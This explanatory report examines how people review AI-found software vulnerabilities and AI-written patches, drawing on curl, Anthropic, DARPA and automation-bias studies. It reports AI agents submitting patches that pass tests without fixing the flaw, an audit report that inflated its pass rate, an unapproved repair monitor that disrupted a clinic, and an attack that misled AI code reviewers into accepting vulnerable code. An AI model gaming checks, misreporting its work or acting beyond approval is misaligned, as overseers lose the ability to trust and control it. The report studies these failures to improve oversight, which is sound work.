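| Confirming them | Showing that a suspected flaw is real | Try to reproduce the flaw on an isolated computer | Whether the evidence is convincing |
| Rating severity | Judging how much harm the flaw could do | Propose a rating | The final rating |
| Reporting | Telling the people who maintain the software | Draft the report | Whether and when to send it |
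| Checking the fix | Making sure a patch (a change to the code) removes the flaw and breaks nothing else | Write and test a patch | Whether to release the patch |

OpenAI's tool, first called Aardvark and now Codex Security, covers most of these steps. According to OpenAI, Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, then attaches a proposed patch for a person to review. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) says the tool validates its findings before anyone spends time on them.

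Even so, people still have a lot to review. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in 30 days Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Reviewing these at two hours each would take about 22,700 hours, or a month's work for roughly 140 experts. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026), a programme in which security engineers review AI findings to spare maintainers some of this work.

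### How many findings do people check?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes detailed figures on human review. It uses Claude to scan open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the findings, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to 2 November 2026:

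| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received after outside review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received without outside review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one finding in six, and Anthropic says this human review limits how many flaws it can report. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received had not been through this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers then have to work out for themselves whether the flaws in those reports exist.

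The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises findings that look critical or highly severe. The confirmed findings also include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code rarely runs.

Some of the reports were also duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to describe the same flaws as other Anthropic findings. A reviewer who checks one report at a time can correctly confirm the same flaw twice.

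Expert reviewers disagreed with Claude more often about a flaw's severity than about whether it was real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports on 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong security skills, had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, agreed with that rating for 1,094 findings (62.4%), judged 493 to be real but less serious, and dismissed 165 as false alarms. The model had overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real flaws.

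Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites an earlier, more favorable figure from Anthropic, which said that contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. It objects that the public could not tell how often the model had flagged sound code. The May figures partly address that objection, but they cover only findings the model had rated high or critical, so they can't show how often it underrates a flaw. An underrated flaw may wait longer for review, since severity helps determine what people check first.

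Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them by November. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every patch, but maintainers are also short of time. According to Anthropic, a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly.

Organisations that pay staff to fix their code can do so faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. It later found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

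The security consultancy SRLabs argues that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success. Users are safer only after a maintainer accepts the report and releases a fix, and the users install it. SRLabs warns that when AI finds flaws faster than people can verify them, teams start to focus on closing reports instead of reducing risk.

### Worthless and useful reports at curl

The open-source project curl is an example of what this is like for the people who receive the reports. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs on hundreds of operating systems, but a small team maintains it. For years the project paid people who reported real security flaws.

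In 2025 AI made it easy to send convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, required people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people and shaming them in public did not stop the reports. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

Useful AI reports were already arriving by then. *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) described a week in which some reports included test code that did not even use curl, while several others were highly accurate. A month later, *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* (Stenberg, 2025) said the team had worked through 809 possible problems from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15%, or roughly 120, were real, and the team fixed them. The accurate reports came from people who knew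 how to use the tools, so the quality of the results depended heavily on the user.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 nearly every report involved AI and most were of very high quality. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI models were also improving, so it is unclear how much the policy achieved.

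Maintainers' work became harder as reports improved, because they can dismiss nonsense quickly but have to investigate a plausible flaw. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours. To recover, the team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg considered the break a success, though he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited.

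In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. It rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. A tool's accuracy can therefore look excellent or poor depending on who defines a real finding. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so they might have accepted more of the 45 a year earlier. Stenberg describes the reported problems as mostly theoretical ones that users tend not to run into.

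The completely wrong finding shows why a person needs to read a proposed fix. The flaw it reported was curl's correct behaviour, and the recommended change would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. The same service had found one of curl's worst flaws in years that September. The maintainers confirmed that flaw within hours and brought forward their next release to fix it.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Anyone can comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability, and the maintainers will reconsider a rating if someone gives a convincing reason. This could spread the review work among more people, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit unfixed flaws. Stenberg accepts that risk for these flaws and keeps reports of more serious ones private.

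### A worked example of triage

Triage means sorting reports by whether the flaws they describe are real and how urgent they are. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, of which 100 describe real flaws. The error rates and times below are invented.

- A *careful reviewer* spends 30 minutes on each report, rejects 10% of the real flaws and accepts 5% of the false alarms.
- A *tired reviewer* spends 10 minutes on each, rejects 30% of the real flaws and accepts 10% of the false alarms.
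- With an *AI filter*, software first tests every report and discards 800 false alarms and 10 real flaws. The careful reviewer then reads the other 190.

| | Careful reviewer | Tired reviewer | AI filter, then careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's hours | 500 | 167 | 95 |
| False alarms accepted | 45 | 90 | 5 |
| Real flaws rejected | 10 | 30 | 19 |

Even the careful reviewer forwards 135 reports, a third of which are false. The filter saves 405 hours and removes most of those false alarms, but it causes nine more real flaws to be missed. The company would have to sample the discarded reports to learn about the ten real flaws that the filter removed.

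The tired reviewer is an example of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings pay less attention to each. Security analysts who monitor company networks face the same risk when most of their alerts are false. Stenberg's account is evidence that maintainers are overloaded, but it doesn't show that they have started rejecting more reports of real flaws. A project could measure this by having a second person recheck a sample of the reports it rejected at quiet and busy times.

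The result changes if most reports are real. Suppose 940 of the 1,000 are real, which is close to the rate at which outside firms confirmed Anthropic's findings. With the same error rates, the careful reviewer would spend 500 hours to remove 57 false alarms and would wrongly reject 94 real flaws. In practice, fewer real flaws would probably be lost, because reviewers rarely reject a flaw they have reproduced. But when a tool is this accurate, reviewers may help more by correcting severity ratings, spotting duplicates and writing short, clear reports than by filtering out false alarms.

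### When a patch passes every automated test

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test how well software could do the whole job on its own. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours searching open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, without human help.

The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). They also found real, unplanted flaws. DARPA first counted 18, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams, helped by extra prize money, had found 83 more in over 30 projects.

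Zhang and colleagues also tested how far automated checks can replace human review of patches. They had two AI coding agents patch the planted flaws and kept the patches that passed three automated checks: the program still built, the flaw no longer triggered and the functional tests passed. Two people independently reviewed these patches and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent (37.7%) and 26 of 57 from the other (45.6%).

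Some of the rejected patches stopped a crash without fixing its cause. Others changed what the program did, including one that gave the wrong colours at the edges of an image. The agents used about $340 of AI services, while the human review took two person-weeks. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the tests would still miss any error they were not designed to detect.

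The competition also required the systems to triage 13 reports of suspected flaws, five of them false. The best system judged ten correctly, only two more than if it had called every report valid. Thirteen reports are too few to say much about AI triage in general.

### Reviewing software that AI wrote

Auditors also have much more code to review because AI now writes so much of it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a study in which one developer reported that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading that many lines would take 25 to 50 hours at an assumed rate of 400 lines an hour.

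People may also understand AI-written code less well. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment by Nishant Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. When participants later had to extend the program without the agent, most of the advantage disappeared. A developer who has to judge a flaw reported in an audit may therefore not know how the code works.

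Ferris and Bonilla's own study, from October 2026, follows a person who could not have reviewed the code at all. The operator of a healthcare practice's software had no formal training in software engineering. AI agents built the system, which handled scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. Each change went through these steps:

1. The operator described a feature and approved or revised the agent's plan.
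2. The agent wrote the code, which then had to pass the project's tests.
3. A separate agent, with no access to the first agent's conversation, reviewed the code.
4. The operator tried the new feature in a private copy of the system.
5. The change went live only if the operator approved it.

The agents had no access to live data. The operator could also have new agents run wider audits, or ask models from several companies a difficult question and have them answer without seeing each other's replies. The separate reviewer was not fully independent, because it came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code and might have missed the same problems.

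Trying each feature worked well for things the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly. The clearest failures were in hidden functions. Some monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without warning. Another report excluded missing checks from its pass rate, so if 80 of 100 checks ran and 76 passed, it would have shown 95% even though the other 20 results were unknown.

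The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed, and recreated old faults to see whether the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the system's checks with four outside sets of security standards and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. This coverage doesn't show the system was secure, since a check can cover the right subject and still fail to detect a flaw. The study also covers only one operator and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the process reduced the number of defects.

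The most serious incident came from a monitor that could act without approval. It misclassified long-running but legitimate work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. The operator had to approve new code before it went live, but not the repairs that the software made afterwards.

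## Which lessons from medicine and law apply to security auditing?

A lesson from medicine or law applies to security auditing only if the conditions that made it true also hold in an audit. Several lessons meet this requirement, above all the finding that people are more likely to miss a problem when software has missed it too. But much of the comparison rests on analogy, because few researchers have studied how people review AI findings in security work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls studies of how a tool's trust signals affect security analysts' decisions "scant". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

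### False reassurance misleads security analysts too

The closest direct test concerns phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or installing harmful software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent made by Microsoft, Bono's employer. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft staff had reported. One group worked without AI, and another saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono reversed some of its verdicts and gave each reversal a plausible justification.

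| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate without AI | Analysts' error rate with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called the email malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Wrongly called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Correctly called it harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Wrongly called it harmless | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. False reassurance from the agent made analysts miss far more threats, just as breast screening readers missed more of the cancers that their software had missed. The agent's false alarms caused few extra errors, partly because almost half the analysts without AI also thought those emails were malicious.

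False reassurance misled many of Bono's participants, even though they were professionals doing a familiar kind of task and their pay depended partly on accuracy. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gave reason to expect a smaller effect, because it found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing their real work than among crowd workers with no stake in the result.

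Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it considers harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this because analysts usually agree with those verdicts anyway. But analysts who saw a false reassurance still caught the threat 54% of the time. Suppose the agent has cleared 900 emails, 20 of them malicious. At the trial's error rates, the options compare as follows:

| Who reads the cleared emails | Threats caught, out of 20 | False alarms |
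|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 11 | 123 |
| Analysts who do not see it | 17 | 308 |

Hiding the verdict catches the most threats but creates the most work. An organisation where one stolen password could expose every patient's record might accept 308 false alarms, while most others probably would not.

AI models that review code show a similar weakness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave 11 model configurations short pieces of code with notes from an analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were false. A false note that a safety check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but a false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. Liu and Gao suggest that models look where a warning points but have a reason to stop looking when a note says the code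 is safe. That could explain the analysts' behaviour too, though neither study tested the explanation directly.

### Should auditors judge first?

Asking doctors for an opinion before they see the AI's answer has achieved little when they can change their opinion afterwards. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports another example, in which medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one 38 times and corrected their own mistake 29 times.

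Liu and Gao tried the same approach with an AI model. Having it judge the code before seeing the notes raised its accuracy by only about five points when the notes contained false assurances. A separate check of each note against the code worked better, raising one model's accuracy in such cases from 54% to 66% in a test on new examples. A second model gained six points, which could be due to chance.

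Separating the check from the original reasoning also appeared to help in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tested AI systems that sort security alerts. Systems that reviewed their own conclusions in the same context sometimes added errors. A new design used a separate AI judge that required stronger evidence before closing an alert, and the share of missed attacks fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The design changed several things at once, so the separate judge may account for only part of the improvement.

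An independent first reading is practical in breast screening, but an independent search of a large program may take an auditor weeks. Auditors could reserve independent searches for code where a missed flaw would do the most harm, such as the code that controls who can log in. When the AI has already reported a flaw, forming an opinion before reading the report adds little, because the auditor can test what it describes.

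### A passed test can mislead like a real citation

Doctors and lawyers have trusted genuine citations that did not support the AI's claim. This lesson applies to audits with little change, because a genuine test can also prove less than it seems to.

Suppose a hospital's appointment system lets patients see other people's records by changing a number in the web address. An audit tool demonstrates the flaw with patient 1002, then proposes a patch that blocks access only to that record. The original test now passes, but patient 1003's record is still exposed. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call a patch that passes the visible tests but leaves the flaw in place a "fake fix". They plan to run hidden security tests to measure how often people submit such patches.

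In a pilot with eight doctoral students, people working without AI submitted two fake fixes, meaning patches that satisfied only the test they were given, and people using AI submitted none. The pilot was far too small to show that AI helps, but it does show that people also write such patches. A reviewer therefore needs to try other ways of triggering the flaw and read the code to see whether the patch removes the cause.

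A reviewer who is given the evidence may still not use it. Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of code beside each of the analyser's notes, but the models still did not detect that the code contradicted the false notes. Whether human auditors make the same mistake is unknown.

Reviewers can also judge a patch by its origin. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of patches, all written by AI. After each choice, the researchers falsely said that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored the supposed origin, but some switched to the patch they thought was human, which is the opposite of automation bias. An auditor could reduce this preference for human work by judging a patch before learning who or what wrote it.

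### Roles, workload and skills

As in medicine and law, naming a reviewer's role is useful in a security audit because each role needs different powers and information. Someone who confirms flaws needs a working copy of the system, while someone who rates their severity needs to know how the client uses the system. Someone who approves patches must be able to block a release.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a clear division of work in a security operations centre, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The AI gathered evidence from several systems and drafted a report, and the analysts used their knowledge of the organisation to make the final decision. An auditor who keeps rejecting the same false alarm could also be responsible for reporting it to the tool's developer, just as the radiologist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) overrides wrong AI outputs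 and reports the pattern.

Matching volume to capacity is in one way easier in security than in medicine, because a company that searches for flaws can slow its reports, while a hospital cannot control how quickly patients fall ill. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seeking agreement with maintainers on a sustainable pace before it sends large numbers of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

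Keeping skills in use matters wherever people take over work that software usually does. Bono's trial provides slight evidence of this. Analysts with at most a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others did. Bono thinks the likely reason is that junior analysts handle more of these emails in their daily work, but the trial did not test that explanation or whether using AI erodes the skill. Auditors can practise easily, without putting anyone at risk, by searching old versions of open-source programs for flaws that maintainers have since fixed and comparing their results with the published list.

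Bono's figures also show why an organisation should monitor the person and the AI together. The agent correctly identified every malicious email before Bono altered its verdicts, yet analysts who saw a correct warning still rejected it 12% of the time. A company that measured only the agent would have missed those errors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that over 57.3% of measures for responsible AI examine the model, while only 3% examine the full system. Those figures cover AI in general, so the shares in security auditing could differ.

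### A flaw can be tested, but a clean report cannot

Auditors' biggest advantage over doctors and lawyers is that they can often confirm a reported flaw within minutes. A diagnosis may take months to confirm, and lawyers may never settle whether an argument was right. Anthropic records a proof of concept (a file or program that triggers the flaw) and steps for reproducing its findings. An auditor who can run a test has less need to trust the AI or rely on a written explanation.

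Even after a flaw has been reproduced, a person still has to judge how serious it is. The test may show that a program crashes without showing that an attacker could reach the faulty code or gain anything from the crash. Some flaws also depend on rare timing or particular hardware. Outside experts disagreed with Claude most often about severity.

There is no equivalent test for an audit that reports no flaws. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anyone who had examined that code and found nothing would have had no sign that they had missed it. Missed cancers usually cause symptoms eventually, so the Swedish screening trial could count them. A missed security flaw may have no visible effect until an attacker uses it, and a careful attacker may leave no trace even then.

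Auditors can estimate how many flaws they missed by having two teams search independently:

Estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both

If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 different flaws between them, so about ten remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely if they use the same AI model.

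### Attackers look for the mistakes

A flaw that an audit misses can be more dangerous than an average error rate suggests, because an attacker can search for it and use it against every user of the program. If skin cancer software misses one cancer in 100, by contrast, no one can exploit the miss to harm the other 99 patients. Law is a closer comparison because opposing lawyers also look for mistakes, but they normally report them to the court, while attackers have good reason to keep them secret.

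Attackers can also try to make AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading descriptions of proposed code changes and refined them until AI reviewers accepted the code. They hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities this way. A high score on ordinary code is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform against someone trying to deceive it. Auditors who plant errors to test their own reviewers should include reassuring comments with some of those errors.

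Users stay exposed while a finding waits for review. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, warned that attackers might independently discover some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, which then held more than 21,000 candidates. Many of these may be false alarms, duplicates or minor problems, so the number does not measure the danger. But a backlog of that size is a reason to review the most serious findings first instead of in the order they arrive.

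Anthropic's policy will also give maintainers less than the previous 90 days to fix flaws before details are published. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high severity and 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. A lone maintainer who needs two weeks to fix each serious flaw and receives six reports at once could fix all six in 90 days but only two in 30. Anthropic may grant a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, which would be enough time to fix a third.

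### No licence requires a person

Licensing keeps people involved in medical and legal decisions even where no rule mentions AI. Security auditors usually hold no comparable licence, so a client can often replace an auditor with a fully automated scan. Usually, no professional board can discipline a careless auditor. Clients who want a competent person to review the findings generally have to require it in the contract.

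Davis and colleagues contrast AI auditing with aerospace, where audits of how an aircraft's parts work together are mandatory and standards require independent, external auditors. They report that AI auditing developed without clear mandates and often lacks independent oversight. They reviewed audits of AI systems, not security audits that use AI, but the contrast suggests that security audit clients could also ask for independence. A contract could require, for example, that the person who confirms the findings does not work for the company that sells the AI tool.

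### Utah's exclusions applied to an audit

Utah's draft law lists five practices that do not count as meaningful review of clinical AI. Nobody appears to have proposed using the list for security audits, so applying it there is an analogy.

| Practice Utah excludes | Example in an audit | Would the exclusion make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking only a sample | An auditor tests one finding in ten | Only partly, since a sample can show how accurate the tool is |
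| Checking after the output has gone out | An auditor tests findings after the maintainers receive them | Usually, except when a flaw is too urgent to wait |
| Confirming only that the system ran | An auditor notes that the scan finished | Yes, because a completed scan may have missed every flaw |
| Letting the output proceed unless someone objects | A patch goes live at five o'clock unless an engineer stops it | Yes for patches, but less so for easily reversed steps during an attack |
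| Review with too many outputs, or too little time or information | An auditor approves 200 findings in an afternoon without seeing the code | Yes, though automated tests can reduce the work |

The second and fourth exclusions are weaker in security because some mistakes are easy to undo. A company can withdraw a mistaken report, and software that blocks a suspicious connection can restore it a minute later. In medicine, a patient may act on a wrong diagnosis before anyone corrects it. However, an automatic block on a hospital's appointment system could harm patients, so the exception for reversible steps should cover only those whose effects the organisation understands.

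The first exclusion conflicts most with ordinary audit practice. Auditors rarely have time to examine every line of a large program, so they choose which parts to search and how deeply. Outside firms likewise check only some of Claude's findings, and Utah itself uses sampling in the later phases of its prescription pilot.

Whether sampling is defensible depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 flaws, and an auditor tests 60 at random and finds that all are real. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 50 of the 1,000 are false alarms. That may be good enough, since a false alarm mostly wastes somebody's time. Suppose instead that the tool clears 1,000 files, and the auditor searches 60 at random and finds no flaws. An attacker may need only one flawed file, and by the same calculation there could still be nearly 50, even if the auditor's search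 was perfect.

Sampling is a reasonable way to measure false alarms, but it is a poor way to show that a system is secure. Auditors who sample should choose some items at random, examine the highest-risk parts in full, and tell the client what nobody checked. They should not describe an unchecked finding as reviewed.

### What the robustness-audit requirements add

A set of requirements published in October 2026 offers a model for such statements. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew up 44 requirements for audits that examine whether an AI system keeps working acceptably when conditions change, such as when its images become blurred. They derived 43 from earlier research and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, then added one that practitioners had suggested. Three of the requirements are especially useful for security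 audits that use AI:

- The audit should state when a person must review a result, and whether that person may correct it, reject it, approve continued operation or stop the system.
- Auditors should reproduce a suspected failure, identify which parts of the system contribute to it, and state which interactions they could not test.
- If limited resources mean fewer tests, the conclusion should cover only what the auditors assessed.

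An audit plan for the hospital's appointment system might require a human reviewer to reproduce every finding the AI rates as high severity. The reviewer could change the rating or reject the finding, but only the hospital's engineers could release a patch. If nobody had time to test the payment system, the auditors would say so in the report and draw no conclusion about that system.

Eighty-one percent of the practitioners supported the human review requirement, though one warned of "rubber-stamping". Others wanted the amount of review to depend on the risk and the reviewer's expertise. Most of the practitioners had three years' experience or less in assessing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Their answers are evidence that the requirements seem sensible, but Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tested them in real audits.

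The requirements also concern audits of AI systems, whereas a security audit may use AI to examine software that contains no AI. Clear roles and honest limits should be useful in both kinds of audit. But unlike Utah's draft, the requirement about human review does not disqualify a reviewer who has too many cases or too little time. An auditor could specify who must approve each finding and still give that person 200 to approve in an afternoon, so a client would need to add a workload limit to the contract.
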